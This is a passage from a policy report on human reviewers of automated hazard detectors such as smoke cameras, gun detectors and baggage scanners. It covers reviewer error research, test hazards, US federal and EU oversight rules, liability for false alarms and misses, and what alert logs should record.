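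The 100% detection rate when either one's rejection counts is too high, because the published counts leave out contraband that both missed. If their errors were independent, both would have missed roughly 38 more bags (339 × 840 ÷ 7,448). But they shared 479 false alarms, twice as many as independent errors would produce, so they probably share misses too, and 38 is likely too low. Over a quarter of these bags needed rejecting, compared with well below 1% in airport screening, so inspectors at a real checkpoint would probably miss a larger share of contraband.

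### Judging first and showing confidence

If assistance weakens people's own judgment, they could judge before seeing the machine's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven medical studies that used this order. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions, then saw the software's answer and made a final decision. None of the seven studies tested showing the answer immediately, so they can't show whether judging first works better. But judging first does provide a record of the doctor's independent opinion, so a hospital can measure whether the software changed it for better or worse.

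Reviewers of alerts can't easily judge an item before knowing the software's result, because they know the software flagged everything in the queue. To allow this, the agency would have to mix in some unflagged items without telling reviewers which they were.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing the software's confidence levels nor providing explanations made a significant difference to how well people and software performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same studies, found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. This may be why explanations made no significant difference overall. People may need such feedback to learn when to trust the software. The link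 is tentative because it comes from comparing different studies.

This seems to conflict with the finding that feedback makes people miss more rare targets. An agency could get the benefit without most of the harm by telling reviewers the outcomes of confirmed alerts and of any dismissed alert that proved real, but not congratulating them on each harmless item they dismiss. These studies didn't test that arrangement. Caruso and colleagues describe work that gives it some support, in which periodic feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them much more willing to report cancers in mammograms. An agency should give accurate feedback, but it can choose which errors to emphasize.

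### Adding known hazards to the queue

There is better evidence for inserting test hazards than for most remedies. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays to every 250 ordinary ones raised that share to as much as 25%, and the researchers told students where the T was after each test. Students then found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms.

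A further experiment with 32 students and two kinds of target used eye tracking to find out why. Tests raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. With or without tests, the students looked at 16 or 17 of the 24 items before answering that there was no target. Tests seem to have led the students to look first at items that resembled the test targets.

Tests do little to help reviewers detect hazards that differ from those in the tests. In one experiment, students searched for two kinds of target. The 67 students whose tests all used the same kind didn't get better at detecting the other. A fire agency that tests its reviewers with bold plumes shouldn't expect them to get better at noticing faint haze, and a school district that tests only with pictures of handguns may not improve its reviewers' detection of rifles.

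Earlier results are less consistent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (FMLink, 2013) describes a simulation of multi-camera surveillance at Carnegie Mellon University, which also suggested that showing guards rare events more often could reduce mistakes. The 108 participants had half an hour of training before a two-hour session.

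Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was fictitious. In the worked example, adding about 100 test alerts to the 1,009 ordinary ones would make a tenth of the queue real or realistic hazards and increase the workload by about 10%.

The tests would also measure the reviewer's misses, which National Highways' annual video test leaves out. If a reviewer confirmed 95 of 100 test alerts, their true confirmation rate would probably be between 89% and 98%, provided the tests were as hard as real alerts. The system must identify test alerts as tests before a confirmation can reach a dispatcher, a safeguard that baggage screening hardly needs.

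### A second reviewer, a cap and a sample of the rest

Rechecking confirmed alerts can remove false alarms, but a second reviewer can catch hazards the first one missed only by checking the dismissed alerts. Suppose that in the worked example a second, equally good reviewer checks every dismissed alert, and a confirmation by either reviewer is enough. If their errors are independent, they keep 99.75% of the true alerts and about 40 false ones, and the total cost falls from 164 units to about 141. But the second reviewer has to read about 980 alerts to save those 23 units, so the second review is worthwhile only if reading an alert costs less than about one fortieth as much as a wasted response.

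Two people will also tend to miss the same difficult hazards, so the real gain would be smaller. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did no better than double screening, so an agency that already has two reviewers may gain little by switching to tests. Having the same person look again is less promising. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw some displays twice and missed the target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

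Limiting alerts per hour would prevent the kind of overload that Norfolk Southern's analyst faced before the East Palestine derailment. Dixon and colleagues' results suggest that removing false alarms would also make people respond faster to the alerts that remained. But a cap that discards the lowest-scoring alerts raises the threshold only at busy times, which may be the most dangerous times for wildfires. It would be safer to rank the alerts, keep the excess in the queue and call in another reviewer when the queue reaches a set length.

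None of these measures finds hazards that the detector didn't flag. To find those, reviewers need to see a sample of unflagged items, which the agency could mix with the alerts and test hazards in the same queue, with nothing to distinguish them. Reviewers would then have to judge each item for themselves, and the agency would learn something about the detector's misses as well as their own. But unflagged items would make real hazards even rarer in the queue. Adding 1,000 of them to the worked example would cut the share of real hazards from 0.9% to under 0.5%, so the agency would need more test hazards to compensate. Mixing also suits bridge photographs better than live gun alerts, because an urgent alert shouldn't wait behind sampled items.

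### From students to trained staff

The low-prevalence effect carries over to trained staff better than the other findings, since radiologists and airport screeners show it in much the same way as students. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and software combined. Training may still help, because experts are more likely to outperform the software, and whether people did so affected how well the two combined.

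The laboratory evidence on alarm fatigue is harder to apply. Dixon's students encountered a failure in half of their trials and had no careers or lives at stake. The air traffic controllers had years of practice and could see the traffic for themselves. A dispatcher reviewing wildfire images has something in common with both groups, being trained and serious about the work but perhaps knowing nothing about a hillside except what the camera shows.

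The effect of long shifts is also uncertain. Laboratory studies often find that people miss more as a monitoring session goes on, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 published studies of such declines and only four from real workplaces. In one of the four, radar operators searching for submarines began to do worse after 30 minutes, and those searching for aircraft after 45. In another, researchers tested 16 radar operators on the job by mixing simulated data into live air traffic, and found no decline.

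## Rules on human oversight and who answers for errors

Laws on automated systems usually require agencies to have people oversee the systems, but seldom require agencies to measure how many errors those people catch. An agency can therefore follow the rules without knowing how well its reviewers catch errors.

### What federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the main rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the memo, which officials usually call M-25-21. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

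The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including weapons detection by law enforcement, testing of public infrastructure whose failure would endanger people, and safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control. An agency can decide that one of these uses isn't high-impact, but an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

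Few of the detectors in the earlier sections fall under M-25-21. The memo covers AI that federal agencies use, so it doesn't bind California's fire service, a Maryland school district, a city police department or a private railroad. ShakeAlert and ProbSevere, the National Weather Service's storm software, are federal, but both might be exempt from the memo's high-impact rules. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, which may exempt much of ShakeAlert. ProbSevere counts as AI because it learned from past storms, but a forecaster who also studies the radar could argue that its probability isn't a principal basis for the warning.

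Before putting a high-impact system into use, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in practice. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can give the system examples and observe the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process and covers data quality, costs and effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a different official signs to accept the risk. If something goes wrong, the signature identifies who accepted the chance of errors.

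Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for problems, including those caused by changes to the software or its surroundings. Operators need regular training on that system, and people affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review where appropriate. The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", a phrase the memo doesn't explain much further. According to a footnote, some safety mechanisms have to act immediately, without human approval. Earthquake alerts are an obvious example.

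The memo's list of risks includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which describes a missed hazard well. But the memo sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't expressly require agencies to count hazards that raised no alert or to test reviewers and software together. An agency could probably comply by testing the software alone and sending its reviewers on a training course. The right to human review doesn't help much with missed hazards, since someone hurt by one has no decision to appeal.

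The minimum practices have two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible, but agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. By the same date, agencies had to follow the minimum practices or stop using the system.

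Two later federal documents leave the minimum practices for safety systems unchanged. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns contracts for language models. In an August 2026 memo, the government's personnel office said some uses of AI in hiring probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

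### What agencies reported in 2026

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact AI uses among the more than 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. The agencies may have done the work, but outsiders can't check what the agencies haven't described.

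Even a complete entry contains little information about errors. Agencies use OMB's form to report whether they have tested the system and whether they train operators, mostly by answering multiple-choice questions. The form has no field for a detection rate or a false discovery rate.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, at the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every risk field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. Several departments hadn't posted updates, among them Transportation, Homeland Security and Commerce, which includes the National Weather Service. When Homeland Security later posted its update, FedScoop found that the department's customs agency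 had removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason.

When an agency decides that an AI use isn't high-impact, the duties attached to that label no longer apply. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they weren't. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had rated as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including a tool for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision.

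Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But the test is whether the system's output is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that its reviewer makes the decision instead. According to Just Security, the Department of Homeland Security made a similar argument under the previous administration's rules, when it rated some tools as not affecting people's rights because a human reviewed the output.

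That argument is weak for a detector whose reviewers see only its alerts. The reviewer may well decide what happens to an alert, but when the software misses a hazard, its output is the only basis for the decision not to review the scan. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover nearly every detector with human review, but it would also cover many trivial tools unless the rule still required a significant effect.

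Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 agency compliance plans, none of which reported an approved waiver. By April 2026 the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using a waiver, for the independent review of a document-search tool. Agencies may not need waivers much when they can reclassify a system instead.

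### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, and the deployer, such as an agency that uses it. Among the systems it lists as high-risk are safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Broadly, a safety component protects people or property, who could come to harm if it failed. AI that detects stopped vehicles and sets warning signs on a French motorway would probably qualify, while software that forecasts next year's traffic wouldn't. (England is outside the EU, so National Highways' radar isn't subject to the Act.)

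The Act also lists systems that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which calls they answer first. A smoke camera or a gun detector comes close to this description, but its vendor could argue that it only alerts a person, who then decides whether to send anyone. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work without materially influencing a decision. As with the American rules, this argument is weak for missed hazards, because the system alerts no one when it misses something.

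Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, an agency must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority matters as much as skill, because Baltimore County's reviewers saw that there was no gun at Kenwood High School, but their cancellation didn't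 stop the principal or the police.

Awareness of automation bias is a low standard. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew that their alarm often sounded falsely but still accepted about a third of its false alarms. The legal duty also falls largely on the provider, although the agency controls many of the causes of the bias, such as how many alerts each reviewer handles and how long a shift lasts. Laux and Ruschemeier criticize this mismatch in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An agency could reduce the problem by testing its own reviewers with false alerts, whatever the provider has done to warn them.

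Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says it has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including those for critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that have their own safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates may get longer. The Act as first adopted gave providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities until August 2030.

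### A disclosure law for New York's police

Local rules matter more for systems such as ShotSpotter, because M-25-21 doesn't bind city police. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, and how they train and audit the people who use it. For a new technology, the police must publish a draft 90 days before using it and give the public 45 days to comment. An inspector general checks compliance.

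The police have published a policy for ShotSpotter, but the law doesn't require them to disclose error rates and doesn't let the public or the city council veto a technology. New Yorkers learned from the comptroller's audit how few alerts officers could confirm.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from various governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when the software is wrong, and that experiments show people generally can't do this reliably, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

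His second argument is that when such a policy fails, its promise of human review still makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt, so agencies buy software they couldn't otherwise defend. When the software makes a mistake, the vendor and the agency can both blame the reviewer.

Cameras on New York's buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets for blocking bus lanes in 2024, more than 870 of them for legally parked vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026). The transit agency said that staff had been reviewing the cases. Without the total number of tickets, we can't tell how often reviewers missed a mistake, but drivers couldn't rely on them to catch even obvious ones.

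Green's first argument is weaker for some hazard detectors. Much of the research on human oversight concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a reviewer can't yet know the outcome. A reviewer looking at a picture of fog or a bag of chips has a better chance of spotting an error. The baggage inspectors in the previous section rejected 90% of the software's false alarms. The argument is strongest for misses, which a reviewer who sees only alerts can't correct, and for false alarms that also look convincing to people.

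He would let agencies keep human reviewers, but an agency would first have to justify using the software and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Requiring evidence is also the best reply to the view that oversight is always a formality, because some reviewers will pass such a test.

The agency could test a hazard detector on recordings already labeled as hazardous or harmless, including hazards that are hard to detect and harmless scenes that resemble them. It would compare the software alone with the software and reviewers together, at the number of alerts expected on a busy day. It should decide beforehand what result would make it cancel the purchase. If the reviewers added little, the agency would have to change their work or buy a better detector.

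Testing delays deployment, and hazards go undetected in the meantime. A pilot in which reviewers judge live alerts but nobody acts on their decisions would provide much of the evidence within months, while existing procedures stay in place. The agency should also set the amount of evidence it needs by the consequences of a false alarm, requiring much less if the result is a needless message on a road sign than if it is a needless visit from armed police.

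### Elish's case against blaming the operator

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator nearest to an automated system's failure can end up blamed for it, even when they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the light meant that the valve was closed, and many accounts of the accident emphasized their errors. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions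 where they had little practice doing so because they usually relied on automation. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the system that put them in that position.

After the East Palestine derailment, Norfolk Southern's analyst could easily have taken the blame for the whole system, but the federal accident investigation also examined the staffing and the procedure.

Operators can still be at fault. Arkansas had good reason to dismiss the Memphis bridge inspector, even though his managers shared the blame. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same information, time and authority would probably have avoided the error. If not, replacing the operator won't prevent similar errors.

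### Who answers for the false alarm at Kenwood

At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff mistakenly forwarded a harmless image, but the district's own reviewers canceled the alert. The principal bears some responsibility for reporting a canceled alert, but the district bears more because it had chosen who received alerts and how they learned of cancellations.

The officers responded to a report of someone with a weapon. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop a person. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers may rely on another department's notice if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If the issuers did not, the stop is unlawful, although the officers who made it may have a defense. By similar reasoning, a court might ask what the police department as a whole knew about the Kenwood alert, since one of its employees had helped cancel it.

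Immunity would limit who pays damages. Individual officers have "qualified immunity" from federal civil rights claims unless they violated a clearly established right, which may be hard to show for something as new as an AI alert. A city or county can't use that defense, but it is liable for such claims only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A badly designed alert procedure might count as such a policy. School boards may have further protection under state law.

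### Who answers for the miss at Antioch

At Antioch High School, no reviewer or responder had an alert to act on before the shooting began, so the parties that could be held responsible for the failure are the vendor, the installer and the school district.

Claims against a public agency are harder to win after a miss than after a wrongful stop. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't require governments to protect people from private violence, so a victim usually has to rely on state negligence law. Tennessee, like many states, allows some negligence claims against local governments but keeps immunity for discretionary decisions. Choosing which detector to buy would probably be discretionary, but failing to repair a camera might not be if the district's own rules required staff to fix it.

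Federal agencies have a similar protection. In 1980 a storm that the National Weather Service hadn't forecast killed several fishermen off New England, where a government weather buoy had been malfunctioning. A trial judge held the government liable, but in *Brown v. United States* (1986) an appeals court reversed the decision because the service had discretion over how it ran its forecasting system.

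Because the agency is partly shielded from liability, plaintiffs have reason to sue the vendor. Claims like those in Antonyous Henin's lawsuit against Omnilert and the installer depend on what the vendor promised, what it knew about its system's missed detections, and whether the gun was ever in the camera's view.

### What the contract can settle

Vendors commonly limit their liability in contracts and decline to guarantee that a system will detect every hazard. Those terms bind the agency, but not necessarily an injured student who never signed them. An agency can negotiate who pays for such claims, but only before it buys the system.

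M-25-21 advises federal agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data, monitor performance after purchase and make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test data. Under a companion memo, M-25-22, agencies should decide at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Cities and school districts could copy these terms.

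A contract for a hazard detector should set limits on both misses and false alarms and name someone other than the vendor to measure them. New York's ShotSpotter contract penalizes only misses. The vendor should have to give notice before changing the software or the threshold, since either change can invalidate earlier tests. If the vendor's staff screen alerts, the agency also needs access to the ones they dismiss.

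### What to keep in the log

None of this responsibility can be traced without records. The table gives the minimum for each alert.

| Entry | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The detector's output, with the software version | Whether high scores really mean likely hazards |
| Threshold | The setting in force at that moment | Whether a different setting would have changed the result |
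| Image or reading | What the reviewer saw, unedited | Whether a competent person could have judged it correctly |
| Reviewer | Who decided, their employer, and how many alerts were waiting | Whether the fault lay with the person or the workload |
| Time | When the hazard appeared, the alert arrived, someone opened it and someone decided | Where any delay occurred |
| Decision | Confirmed, dismissed or canceled, and who received and opened the message | Whether the decision reached the people acting on it |
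| Reason | A short explanation, such as "smoke, but a planned burn" | Which mistakes recur, and what the software should learn |
| Outcome | What responders found, with "unknown" as a separate answer | How many alerts were false |

A log can easily leave out how many alerts were waiting and when people opened messages. Without these details, an overloaded reviewer can look careless. At Kenwood, a record of who had opened the cancellation would have been more useful than a record that the system had sent it.

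A log of alerts doesn't include the hazards that the detector missed. When an emergency call or an accident reveals one, someone should add it to the log and look up what the detector recorded at the time. The lookup is possible only if the system also keeps scores for the scans it didn't flag. At 100 bytes per score, California's 7 million wildfire images a day would require about 700 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the storage the images themselves take up.

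Federal records rules may not require an agency to preserve alerts that its vendor dismissed and never passed on. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that AI outputs are likely to be federal records if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. Information that stays on an outside company's platform isn't necessarily a record. The guidance is mainly about chatbots, but the same reasoning could apply to dismissed alerts. The contract should require the vendor to hand them over.

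The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for many hazards. Henin sued about 16 months after the Antioch shooting, and inspectors found the Memphis fracture at least five years after it became visible. An agency should keep the full log at least until the deadline to sue has passed, and longer where the hazard develops slowly.

Keeping everything for years would create a privacy risk, because many of these logs contain pictures of children or recordings made in the street. The Policing Project describes an officer who used a license plate system to track his estranged wife. Agencies can reduce the risk by keeping scores for all scans but images only for alerts, known misses and a small random sample, and by logging who opens the images.
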